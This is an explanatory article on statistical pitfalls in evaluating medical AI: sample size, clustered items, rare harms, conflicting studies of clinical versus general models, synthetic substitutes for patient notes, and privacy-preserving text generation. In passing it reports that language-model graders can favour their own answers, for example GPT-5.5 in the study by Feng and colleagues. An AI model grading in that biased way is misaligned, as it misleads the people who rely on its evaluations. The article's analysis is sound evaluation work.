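Before running a test, a team can work out how large a difference it is likely to detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The smallest difference that meets this standard, the minimum detectable effect, is roughly

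(1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d* / *n*).

When two models disagree on 20 of 100 test items, the smallest lead the test can reliably detect is about 12 points. The result is significant only if one model wins at least 15 of the 20 disagreements. A model with a true lead of 12 points wins 16 on average, and at least 15 about 80% of the time.

A model with a true lead of 5 points would reach the 10-point threshold for detection only about one time in five, and its measured lead would then be at least twice the true one. Small tests therefore miss most modest improvements and exaggerate those they detect.

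| Items | Margin around a score of 80% | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power, if models disagree on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 12 points |
| 300 | 4.5 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 4 points |
| 3,000 | 1.4 points | 2 points |

For *MedHELM*, Bedi and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect of each of their 35 benchmarks, averaged over pairs of the nine models. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ranges from 0.007 for MedDialog, where models summarize conversations between patients and doctors, to 0.092 for RaceBias, where they judge whether an answer contains racial bias. It is at least 0.05 for ten benchmarks, including one on choosing patients for clinical trials (0.087).

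A jury of models scores the MedDialog summaries, and if it gives most of them similar marks, the differences between models vary little from item to item. The random error is then small, but the calculation doesn't cover any bias in the jury's marks, so MedDialog's low value does not make it the most informative benchmark.

Bedi and colleagues say the values support the significance of the differences they found between models. That can only be true for differences larger than the values, but their main ranking counts differences of any size. It uses win rates, the share of comparisons in which a model beats a rival on a benchmark, so a lead of 0.01 on RaceBias counts as much as a lead of 0.20. The top four models had win rates of 66%, 64%, 64% and 63%. Each rate comes from 280 comparisons (35 benchmarks and eight rivals), so about six comparisons separate first and second place. A few near-ties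 going the other way could reorder the top four.

### Many notes from few patients

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Ten notes about the same patient are not, because they repeat the same diagnoses and often the same sentences, and a system that misreads one will probably misread others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. Here it is 0 if success on one of a patient's notes says nothing about success on the others, and 1 if the system always gets all of a patient's notes right or all of them wrong. With *m* notes per patient, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

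1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

A test set of 500 notes from 50 patients, ten each, with a within-patient correlation (*ρ*) of 0.3, has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. It therefore gives the same precision as 500 / 3.7 ≈ 135 independent notes. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 500 independent notes. Labeling ten times as many notes from the same patients would raise the equivalent number only to 163, while labeling one note from each of 500 patients would raise it to 500.

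The same applies to items that share a template or an original case. NOHARM (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*) tests advice on requests that doctors sent to specialists. Its 1,100 items are 100 real cases and 1,000 variants, in which physicians altered details without changing the right advice. A system that fails on a case will therefore probably fail on many of its variants. If *ρ* were 0.8, the 1,100 items would give about as much information as 122 independent ones.

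Wu and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew whole cases at random, each with all its variants, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. Following the tested systems' advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

The lowest rates, from 2.9% to 5.4%, belonged to four tools made for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering. The differences among the four were not statistically significant. If the 1,100 items had been independent, the gap between 2.9% and 5.4% would have been about three standard errors, and an analyst would have declared a winner. One of the companies, Doximity, boasted anyway that it had outranked its competitor OpenEvidence, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm.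 Should doctors trust them?*

Clustering can also distort a headline figure. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a study that led to reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the failures came from only two invented scenarios, with roughly 85% from one of them. If so, the 52% depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote, and rerunning them thousands of times would not make it a better estimate for emergencies in general.

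### Small groups and rare harms

An overall score can be fairly precise while the scores for particular groups of patients are nearly useless. A group that makes up 5% of a 300-item test has 15 items. If the system gets 12 of them right, its accuracy for the group is 80%. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 55% to 93%, so the system could be wrong on nearly half of this group's items or more accurate for this group than for everyone else.

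In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The set covers 30 specialties, an average of about 21 questions each, and the team acknowledges that it is of limited use for judging performance in any single specialty. Also, if a system is equally accurate for 20 groups and an analyst tests each one against the rest at the usual 5% level, about one group will look different by chance.

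Serious harms are usually rare, so a small test may contain none. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). A system that causes no harm in 300 test cases could therefore still have a true rate of up to about 1%. Feng and colleagues report that US physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day. A tool used that much would give more than 10,000 harmful answers a day if its rate were 1%.

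A team would need about 3,000 cases without an error to be reasonably sure that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Distinguishing a system that causes harm in 1% of cases from one that causes harm in 2% would take about 2,300 cases for each, if they were tested on separate samples. A team can find more failures with fewer cases by choosing dangerous ones, but the resulting failure rate applies only to cases of that kind.

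### General models against clinical tools

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of AI systems by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York. They tested two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The test had 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 HealthBench items and 100 queries that clinicians had sent to NYU's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the 100 queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written which answer.

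The general models outscored the medical AI tools on all three sets. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives MedQA scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The table shows the HealthBench scores from the same report and the physicians' ratings from Vishwanath and colleagues' *Peer Review File* (2026). The physicians also rated Google's AI-generated search summaries.

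| System | HealthBench score | Physicians' mean rating of answers to real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

Random error is unlikely to explain these gaps. Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA is about five standard errors, even without pairing their answers by question. On the real queries, every significant difference was between one of the three general models and one of the other three systems, and each of the 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

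The reviewers' most serious objections concerned bias. The first version of the paper used no real queries, only MedQA and HealthBench. Both are public, so the general models could have seen the questions in training. OpenAI had made HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The team had also queried the general models through APIs but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because the companies behind those tools offered no API.

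In response, the researchers added the 100 real queries, which had never been public, and replaced the single grader with a vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same general models they were testing. One reviewer called the panel an improvement but said some circularity remained, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. The concern has some basis, since Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a later model, markedly favored its own answers when judging.

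The researchers queried all three general models in February 2026, but some of the clinical tools' answers dated from September or November 2025. Those older answers would not reflect any improvements to the tools in the months between.

A reviewer also objected to drawing conclusions about two categories of AI from two clinical tools and three general models. This is another example of the clustering problem, because a thousand questions can be enough to establish that Gemini beats OpenEvidence on questions of that kind, but a claim about clinical tools in general has a sample size of two. The researchers removed their analysis by category, although the paper's title still refers to "Specialized Clinical AI Tools" as a group.

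The study's safety results are its weakest statistically. The team reported no significant difference between systems in harmful answers (Cochran's Q = 4.00, P = 0.55). The test would give that value if, for example, only two of the 600 answers were harmful, from different systems and to different queries. With so few harmful answers, the test could miss one system being several times as dangerous as another.

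OpenEvidence publicly criticized the study and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract it. Besides contamination, the company objected that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style, citing an answer that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. It also said the researchers had not been open about how they selected the real queries. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the NYU team had asked for access to OpenEvidence's API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal and university required.

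The contamination objection is strong for MedQA and HealthBench but does not apply to the unpublished queries, where the clinical tools also did worse. OpenEvidence has also publicized exam results itself, announcing in September that its new model, Darwin, had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

The study by Feng and colleagues followed within weeks and reached the opposite result. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to questions in their own specialty. OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, with an interval from 18.4 to 30.8. The interval hardly changed when the team resampled physicians instead of questions.

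None of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. Those who already had an OpenEvidence account preferred its answers by 33.8 points, and those who did not preferred them by 22.6 points.

Both studies found differences much too large to be random error, so a larger version of either study would probably have produced the same result. Each used real questions from people who had chosen a tool on the side that won. One used questions that NYU clinicians had asked GPT, and the other used questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries tended to be short and the OpenEvidence queries far longer.

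The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench. When language models graded answers against OpenAI's rubrics, OpenEvidence scored well below the general models. When physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions directly, they preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14.1 points. The studies used different model versions, and Feng and colleagues accessed OpenEvidence through its API, so we can't tell how much of the reversal is due to the grading. A hospital choosing between these tools would learn more from 100 questions from its own clinicians than from another thousand of either kind.

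### When a small set is enough

A small test can be enough to reject a bad system. Suppose a supplier claims 95% accuracy and the system gets five of the first 20 notes wrong. If the claim were true, five or more errors would happen only about once in 400 such tests. A hospital can reject the system without further testing, provided the 20 notes are a fair sample and the labels are right.

Pairing helps most when a system is rarely right on one version of a note and wrong on the other. Suppose a hospital runs one system on 300 notes before and after de-identification, and six answers change from right to wrong while six change from wrong to right. The estimated effect of de-identification on accuracy is zero, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. If the hospital had used 300 original notes and 300 different de-identified ones, the margin would have been 6.4 points at 80% accuracy.

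A few hundred items can also be enough for a narrow target. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases drawn at random from a pool of 5,107. For a yes-or-no measure at 80%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and because the draw was random, the estimate applies to the whole pool. The 12 categories of care average only about 42 cases each, so results by category are much less certain. A larger sample from the pool would not show how well it resembles the patients who visit Kenyan clinics, because that depends on how the cases were written.

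## Invented, translated and published cases as substitutes for patient records

Hahn (2025), in *Clinical document corpora*, found 71 distinct collections of German medical text in publications since 2000. Of these, 32 contain real clinical documents, and nearly all are closed to outsiders. The other 39 are substitutes, and almost all are open. The substitutes consist of three sets translated from English, three synthetic sets, 16 sets of professional texts such as journal articles and drug labels, and 17 sets of texts less closely related to clinical care, such as social media posts about health.

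German medical text is therefore available, but Hahn asks how valid it is as a substitute for hospital notes. The survey found no systematic way to compare the two. Validity probably varies with the type of document, and a standard German list has more than 400 types. A drug label, for instance, contains the same drug names as a discharge summary but doesn't mention that a patient stopped taking the drug last week.

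### Who writes the substitutes

| Substitute | Writer and starting point | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam vignettes | Examiners, from a point they want to test | Medical knowledge and an agreed answer | Abbreviations, clutter and missing facts |
| Published case reports | Doctors, from a real patient | Real symptoms and test results | Ordinary patients and the style of notes |
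| Translated records | Translators or software, from real notes | Most of the content, sometimes the labels | Native wording and local medical customs |
| Records of fictitious patients | Clinicians, from a scenario | Professional vocabulary and layout | The haste and accidents of real care |
| Acted consultations | People playing doctor and patient | Turn-taking and spoken language | Real illness and distress |
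| Text generated without real notes | A language model, from instructions | Control over the cases and labels | Any direct link to a hospital's notes |
| Text generated from real notes | A language model trained on notes or shown them | Some of a hospital's style and mix of cases | Some privacy, and details of unusual cases |

Someone has already decided which facts matter in exam vignettes, such as those in MedQA, and in published cases, whereas the reader of a hospital note has to decide this. A case report is written by someone who knows the diagnosis, so it can leave out the complaints that led nowhere.

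Translated records keep more of the clutter of real notes, but they also reflect a foreign health system. *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French* (Tannier, Abbara and colleagues, 2026) mentions a German translation of the 2018 n2c2 drug dataset. The patients, prescriptions and documentation habits in it are still those of a Boston hospital. Translations also need thorough human review.

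Some resources do not fit neatly into one of these types. GraSCCo consists of 63 German discharge summaries and case reports that its makers rewrote until re-identification was virtually impossible. JSynCC takes operation reports and cases from medical textbooks, which avoids the privacy obstacle, but the textbooks' copyright prevents free distribution.

### French reports on invented patients

PARHAF contains 7,394 hospital reports on 5,009 fictitious patients. The writers were 104 French residents (doctors in specialist training) from 18 specialties.

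Tannier and colleagues drew combinations of diagnosis, treatment, age, sex and length of stay from billing data on about 18 million French hospital stays in 2024, and turned each into a short scenario. Each scenario gave a medical resident the patient's name, age and main diagnosis, along with ten other diagnoses chosen at random from those that often accompany the main one. The resident invented the rest and wrote it up, usually following a template for a discharge summary, operation report or similar document. The team discouraged generative AI because it could affect the content and style.

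If the team had drawn conditions in proportion to their frequency, common ones would have filled the dataset. If *f*<sub>i</sub> is the frequency of condition *i*, they instead aimed for a sampling probability proportional to

min(*p*<sub>max</sub>, √*f*<sub>i</sub>).

Below the cap, *p*<sub>max</sub>, a condition 100 times as common as another is only ten times as likely to appear. The team then adjusted the numbers to fit the specialties of the residents it could hire. An average score on the reports therefore does not estimate performance across French hospital stays. Each report comes with its main diagnosis, so someone with national figures could reweight the results, but only for diagnoses that PARHAF includes.

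A second resident checked that each report was medically coherent and followed the instructions, and reviewers rejected 3.6% of them. Software then checked the structure, for example whether each patient had the expected number of documents. The project took 5,518 hours of work and cost about €495,000, or €67 per report. That price does not include labels for most tasks, since the reports are unannotated plain text.

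The team released 6,185 reports and is temporarily withholding the other 1,209, so that future models can be tested on reports that were not in their training data. A hospital could hardly publish some of its records and keep others as a hidden test set without first solving the privacy problem.

Tannier and colleagues recommend PARHAF for comparing French language models, but they say that results on it are not evidence of clinical performance and do not generalise to real hospitals. Their caution is justified, because they did not compare PARHAF's invented reports with real ones. Even the recommended use assumes that the model that performs best on invented reports will also perform best on real ones.

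### Generated notes for Australian general practice

*SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) contains 500 notes written by OpenAI's GPT-5 in the style of Australian general practice, for which there were practically no public notes. Songsiritat, a GP, chose conditions from the national training curriculum and weighted them using BEACH, a long-running study of what Australian GPs see. The instructions also varied the remoteness of the town and the setting, from ordinary clinics to home visits and telehealth. Each note has an imaginary author with particular habits of abbreviation, structure and spelling.

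The notes are much less tidy than exam vignettes. In one, a tiler comes in with a swollen knee, has neglected his diabetes and needs forms for public housing. In another, a patient with a sprained ankle demands an MRI and strong painkillers and leaves unhappy without them.

A language model screened the notes for serious errors, such as a drug prescribed for the wrong condition, and Songsiritat reviewed and corrected the notes it flagged. Most complaint categories have a share within two percentage points of their share in BEACH. The largest gap is in "other", which covers everything outside the 27 named categories and accounts for 40.4% of complaints in BEACH and 28.1% in the generated notes. The dataset also contains no notes about children.

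To test the generated notes, Songsiritat used them to train MedCAT, a program that links words in a note to standard medical concepts. One pass through the notes raised its F1 score for finding the exact words and the exact concept from 58.8 to 63.4 out of 100. But the test consisted of 19 fictional notes that Songsiritat had written and labeled. Because the same doctor had also designed the training notes, the improvement could partly reflect one person's idea of what a GP's note looks like. Songsiritat acknowledges that fictional test notes may overestimate performance and plans a comparison with real ones, subject to ethics approval.

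### Acted consultations

ACI-Bench is a benchmark for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It pairs each consultation with a reference note, so evaluators can compare the software's draft with the reference. PriMock57, a similar dataset, uses mock consultations.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, describe these sets as carefully annotated but small, ranging from tens to a few hundred consultations, all from primary care. They are therefore precise enough to distinguish systems that differ a lot, but provide little evidence of how a system handles an ambulance crew's radio report or a nurse's handover.

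Acting preserves much that a written case loses, such as interruptions and the order in which facts come out. It is less reliable at reproducing how patients talk about their own illness. Apartsin and Aperstein list features of such talk that are hard for software, including references to "the small white pill" and corrections like "two tablets, actually one". An actor may say such things, but only if the script includes them or the actor invents them. A patient who is frightened, in pain or trying to hide how much they drink is likely to leave out more than an actor who knows the case.

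### The same systems on invented and real text

The most direct way to check a substitute is to run the same systems on it and on real notes. Brekke, Rama and colleagues (2021) did this for Norwegian in *Synthetic data for annotation and extraction of family history information*. A cardiologist wrote 477 sentences about families with heart disease, such as one about an uncle who survived a cardiac arrest. The systems had to label relatives, conditions, ages and other details. The team later got access to the notes of 350 patients with genetic heart disease at Oslo University Hospital, and the clinician who had labeled the invented sentences did the same for 183 sentences from those notes.

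The main system was a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of trained classifier. The baseline was a dictionary that gave each word its most frequent label in the training data. The team also tried a conditional random field (CRF), which labels a whole sentence at once. All three were trained only on invented sentences. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, weighted by how common each label is.

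| System | All words, invented text | All words, real notes | Labeled details only, invented text | Labeled details only, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 75.6 | 68.4 |
| CRF | 81.7 | not tested | 71.9 | not tested |
| Dictionary | 63.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 58.1 |

Brekke and colleagues conclude that the system generalises well, with a small loss of accuracy. The loss is under two points when the score includes words that should have no label, but these make up 68% of the real text and are easy to get right. On the details a cardiologist would want, the SVM lost about seven points, and it found only half of the words that gave someone's age.

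The comparison probably also makes the invented text look like a better substitute for real notes than it is. The SVM was trained on all the invented sentences for the test on real notes, but on only four fifths of them at a time for the test on invented text. The extra training data would tend to raise the score on real notes and make the drop in score look smaller.

The ranking held for the two systems that the team tested on both kinds of text. The SVM led the dictionary by 13 points on details in the invented sentences and by 10 in the real ones, but a trained classifier should beat a word list on almost any text. The SVM and the CRF were closer, about four points apart on invented details. The team did not run the CRF on real notes because it had done worse on the invented ones, so nobody can tell whether dropping it was right. Researchers often use benchmarks to make this kind of decision.

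These systems are also far simpler than current language models, which have not learned their task from the invented text, so their scores might drop less on real notes. A convincing test of rankings would need perhaps ten current models, all scored on both invented and real text labeled under the same rules. If the models ranked in nearly the same order on both, a developer could use the open set to choose a model even though the scores on it were too high.

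Most research on synthetic text examines whether it is good for training rather than for evaluation. Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 papers in *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* and concluded that synthetic text has a moderate ability to replace real documents but is much better as a supplement to them. Apartsin and Aperstein report that most studies of synthetic medical conversations test the trained system on more synthetic conversations, so the results don't show how it performs with real patients.

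Synthetic notes were useful for training the Antwerp de-identification software. But text that is good for training can still make a poor test, because a test also has to contain the right difficulties in roughly the right proportions.

### Whether generated tests are circular

There is a good argument for distrusting tests that language models wrote. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, so the tests may leave out the errors, contradictions and rare cases that cause models to fail in practice. The text may also be especially easy for models similar to the generator. Scores would then be too high for all models, and most inflated for the similar ones.

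A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software usually limits the choice to likely ones. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) describes a common method that keeps only the 10 to 100 most likely tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000 or more. But the probabilities depend on the instructions, so a model that would rarely mention Addison's disease unprompted will write about it when someone asks for a patient who has it.

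A designer can put rare cases and errors back into a synthetic dataset, as Songsiritat did in SynGP500 with typing mistakes and less common diseases. The dataset will still lack whatever the designer didn't think of or didn't want. SynGP500 probably has too few of the one-line entries that doctors write when they are rushed, because Songsiritat wanted every note to contain something useful. Its smaller "other" category also suggests that it leaves things out.

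Generators also make mistakes. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues list wrong pronouns and impossible phrases such as "Hepatitis C deficiency", mostly from older models. These mistakes make the text harder but not more realistic, because doctors don't make them.

Human writers do not avoid the problem entirely. PARHAF's reviewers rejected medically incoherent reports, and Songsiritat corrected drugs with the wrong indication. Both checks are sensible for training data, but real records contain incoherent histories and wrong prescriptions that a system has to handle.

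How much rare cases and messy notes reduce a model's accuracy depends on the model and on what is unusual. Hahn describes an experiment in three German eye departments, where a model trained at one hospital assigned diagnosis codes at the other two. It was mostly accurate on common disorders, but its accuracy on others, particularly rare ones, varied considerably. The departments also used abbreviations that only their own staff understood. Current models do very well on rare diseases when the case is clearly described, as Microsoft's results on journal cases show. For these models, the lack of local abbreviations and muddled histories in substitute cases may matter more than the lack of rare diagnoses.

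The claim that generated text favours related models has the least direct evidence. Models can prefer their own answers when grading, as Feng and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, but reading a note is a different task from judging an answer. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that a model checking generated text may also approve errors because it shares the generator's blind spots.

An evaluator could measure any such advantage by having two models write notes from the same scenarios and testing both models on both sets. Suppose that model A scores 90% on its own notes and 84% on B's, while model B scores 85% on A's notes and 87% on its own. The combined advantage is

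(90 − 84) − (85 − 87) = 8 points,

or an average of four points for each model on its own text. If A's notes were simply easier, both models would do better on them and the difference would cancel out.

### Known answers and controlled changes

The designer of a generated case can change one fact and leave everything else alone. SynGP500, for example, adapts treatment to location. A patient with a major heart attack in a city can have a stent straight away, while one in a remote town needs a clot-dissolving drug and transport to a hospital. An evaluator could write the same case twice, changing only the town, and see whether a model changes its advice. Real records don't allow this test, because two patients would differ in many other ways and American notes de-identified under Safe Harbor would not name the town.

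The designer also chooses the label before the text exists. If the instructions specify that a message describes an emergency, the label is "emergency", and nobody has to annotate the message afterwards. But the text may not match its label. A model told to write an urgent message could leave out the symptom that makes it urgent, and a system that correctly classified the message as non-urgent would be marked wrong. Apartsin and Aperstein therefore use a second model to check the labels in several of their datasets.

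These advantages make generated cases useful for finding specific faults. If a model gives the city treatment to the remote patient, it has a fault that probably matters in practice too. But a model that passes may still fail when the town appears only in a letterhead, or when two parts of the record disagree about where the patient lives.

### Patients' details in generated text

A generator trained on real notes can reproduce parts of them. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues describe models that copied long passages, which may contain a combination of treatments that only one patient had. A phrase such as "the accident was widely reported in the press" can also let a reader identify a person, even if the text contains no name. Another risk is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a certain patient's record was in the training data.

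De-identifying the notes before training reduces the risk but doesn't remove these passages. Generated text that more closely resembles real notes is a better substitute for them, but it also tends to be less private. General models may carry some risk too. Songsiritat points out that the contents of GPT-5's training data are unknown and that the model may recombine patterns from clinical text it was trained on.

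Differential privacy mathematically limits such leaks. It requires the probability of every possible output to stay nearly the same whether or not any one patient's note is included. InvisibleInk, a method that Vinod and colleagues tested on MIMIC notes and other texts, applies this idea each time a model chooses a token.

The model first scores every possible next token without seeing any private note. Call these scores *φ*<sub>pub</sub>. It then scores the tokens again *B* times, each time with a different private note in view, which gives *φ*<sub>1</sub> to *φ*<sub>B</sub>. The software takes the difference that each note makes, cuts off any difference larger than a limit *C* in either direction, and adds the average back:

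*φ* = *φ*<sub>pub</sub> + (1/*B*) Σ clip<sub>C</sub>(*φ*<sub>i</sub> − *φ*<sub>pub</sub>).

It then chooses the next token at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. Adding or removing one note can change a token's score by at most *C*/*B*.

Suppose *C* is 1, *B* is 8 and one of the eight notes mentions a very rare disease. If the model were given only that note, the name of the disease might gain 6 points, multiplying its odds by e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. After clipping and averaging, the note adds only 1/8 of a point, which multiplies the odds by about 1.13. If all eight notes mentioned the disease, the name's odds would rise by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7.

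This protects the patient, but the generated notes will seldom contain anything that appears in only one real note, while common patterns survive much better. A test made this way may therefore be weakest on the rare cases that the circularity argument is about. A better algorithm can't solve this problem completely, because the method has to suppress details that identify one patient.

The generated text is also generally of lower quality, though developers can reduce this loss by using more computation. An earlier method produced incoherent text unless it used at least 50 to 100 private notes for each generated one, which took 100 or more times as much computation as ordinary generation. Vinod and colleagues report high-quality text with less than four to eight times the ordinary computation. Their method saves computation mainly by clipping only what a private note adds, so it does not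 use up its privacy allowance on grammar and general knowledge.

### Journal cases and Microsoft's diagnostic system

Published cases avoid most of these privacy problems, and one widely reported result is based on them. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its system MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October.

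*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the study turned 304 journal cases into a simulation. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals only what is asked for. This is much closer to practice than an exam vignette, because the system has to work out which facts to look for. One such system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose tests.

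The published cases did not include results for every test that someone might order. At first the Gatekeeper answered "not available" when a result was missing, but this revealed which tests were not relevant to the diagnosis, so the team had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including real and invented findings, and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

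Invented results that always fit the case remove one risk of ordering many tests. If 20 tests each have a 5% chance of a misleading abnormal result, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, and a doctor then has to decide whether to pursue it. In the simulation, misleading results can come only from the original case, so extra tests cost money but seldom mislead the player. This could favour a system that orders tests freely, though MAI-DxO also did well with a limited budget.

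In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o4-mini was the Gatekeeper, its o3 judged the diagnoses, and the main version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3. If o3 had favoured its own diagnoses, the system's score would have been too high. Physicians checked this by grading 56 diagnoses from the system and 56 from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge on five in total, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. Using related models seems to have had little effect on the score in this case.

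The choice of cases matters more, because the journal picks difficult and instructive ones. None of the patients turns out to be healthy or to have something harmless, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. Assuming that common symptoms have common causes, which is usually right in a clinic, often leads to the wrong diagnosis in these cases.

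The physicians were also generalists, although in practice many of these patients would see a specialist or a team of specialists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Science* study, notes that the comparison did not include specialists. In the 2025 version, physicians scored 20% and could not look anything up, because they might have found the published case. Access to references probably explains some of the rise to 36%.

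Published cases can also be in a model's training data. Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training cutoffs, and the system did about as well on them as on the older ones. This is good evidence against memorisation in the 2025 models, but it may not apply to newer models, whose training data may include those cases.

The emergency cases in the *Science* study, which came from the MIMIC-IV-ED collection of emergency records, partly address the objection about selection. Compared with the journal cases, the physicians did 11 points better and the system three points worse, so its lead shrank from 47 points to 33. The lead is still very large, but its size depends heavily on which patients are in the test. Surprisingly, the physicians got fewer than half of these more typical cases right, which suggests that the simulation or the scoring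 made the task harder for them than ordinary work.

A different study in *Science*, which Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covered in April, used real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston without converting them into a question-and-answer simulation. OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it at triage in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for doctors. This 12-point lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's, but o1 was also a much older model, so the difference can't be attributed to the simulation alone. Microsoft's simulation did not measure patient outcomes, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the company plans a hospital study.

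## What text-only datasets leave unmeasured

A modality is a form of data, such as text, images, sound, waveforms or structured values (the numbers and codes in database fields). Emergency doctors may use most of these within an hour of meeting a patient, but researchers seldom test language software on more than one or two. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers on such software for emergency care. Text was the main input in 43 of them, 22 used structured values, and only four used medical images.

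A dataset can be narrow because it leaves out a modality or because it contains only one type of document. Many MIMIC benchmarks rely on discharge summaries, which doctors write when they already know how the case turned out. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, warn that these summaries may omit distracting observations, competing explanations and the uncertainty that doctors felt at the time. A dataset can also include only one note per patient, even when the decision depends on years of history.

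*FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction models on the records of about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York, from 1986 to 2023. It covered long histories, requiring at least two years of records before each prediction, but it used only structured values and no notes or images.

### Why datasets narrow

Yan and colleagues say text dominates because it is easy to collect and annotate. Other modalities bring privacy problems that a program searching notes for names would not catch. Software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a head scan, a recording preserves the patient's voice, and some X-rays have the patient's name in the image.

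Adding other types of data to text datasets is also difficult in practice. Hospitals often keep notes, scans and heart tracings in separate systems. Recording a consultation means asking everyone in the room for permission, whereas staff write the note anyway. Different specialists also have to label each type of data, such as a radiologist for scans and a cardiologist for heart tracings.

Linking modalities makes patients easier to identify. Suppose that 1,000 patients in a dataset share a woman's age, sex and diagnosis. If one in 50 of them has a metal plate in the wrist on an X-ray, 20 remain. If one in 20 of those has a pacemaker that shows on a heart tracing, only she remains, although none of these facts alone would identify her.

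Linking also shrinks the dataset, because few patients have every type of data. To build a diagnostic benchmark, Schwethelm and colleagues started with 300,720 hospital admissions and kept the 27,963 that had suitable diagnoses and sufficiently complete evidence. The remaining patients are not a random sample, since doctors order a scan when they suspect something it could show. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) excluded pneumonia cases without chest imaging, which can be missing when a transferred patient's X-ray report arrives on paper.

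### One patient with chest pain

An invented patient, a 61-year-old smoker, comes to an emergency department an hour after he first felt pressure in his chest. The doctor writes:

A 61-year-old man who smokes and has hypertension has had central chest pressure for an hour and is sweating. His ECG shows new T wave inversion in V2–V4 but no ST elevation. His troponin is 11. His chest X-ray is clear, and the mediastinum is not widened.

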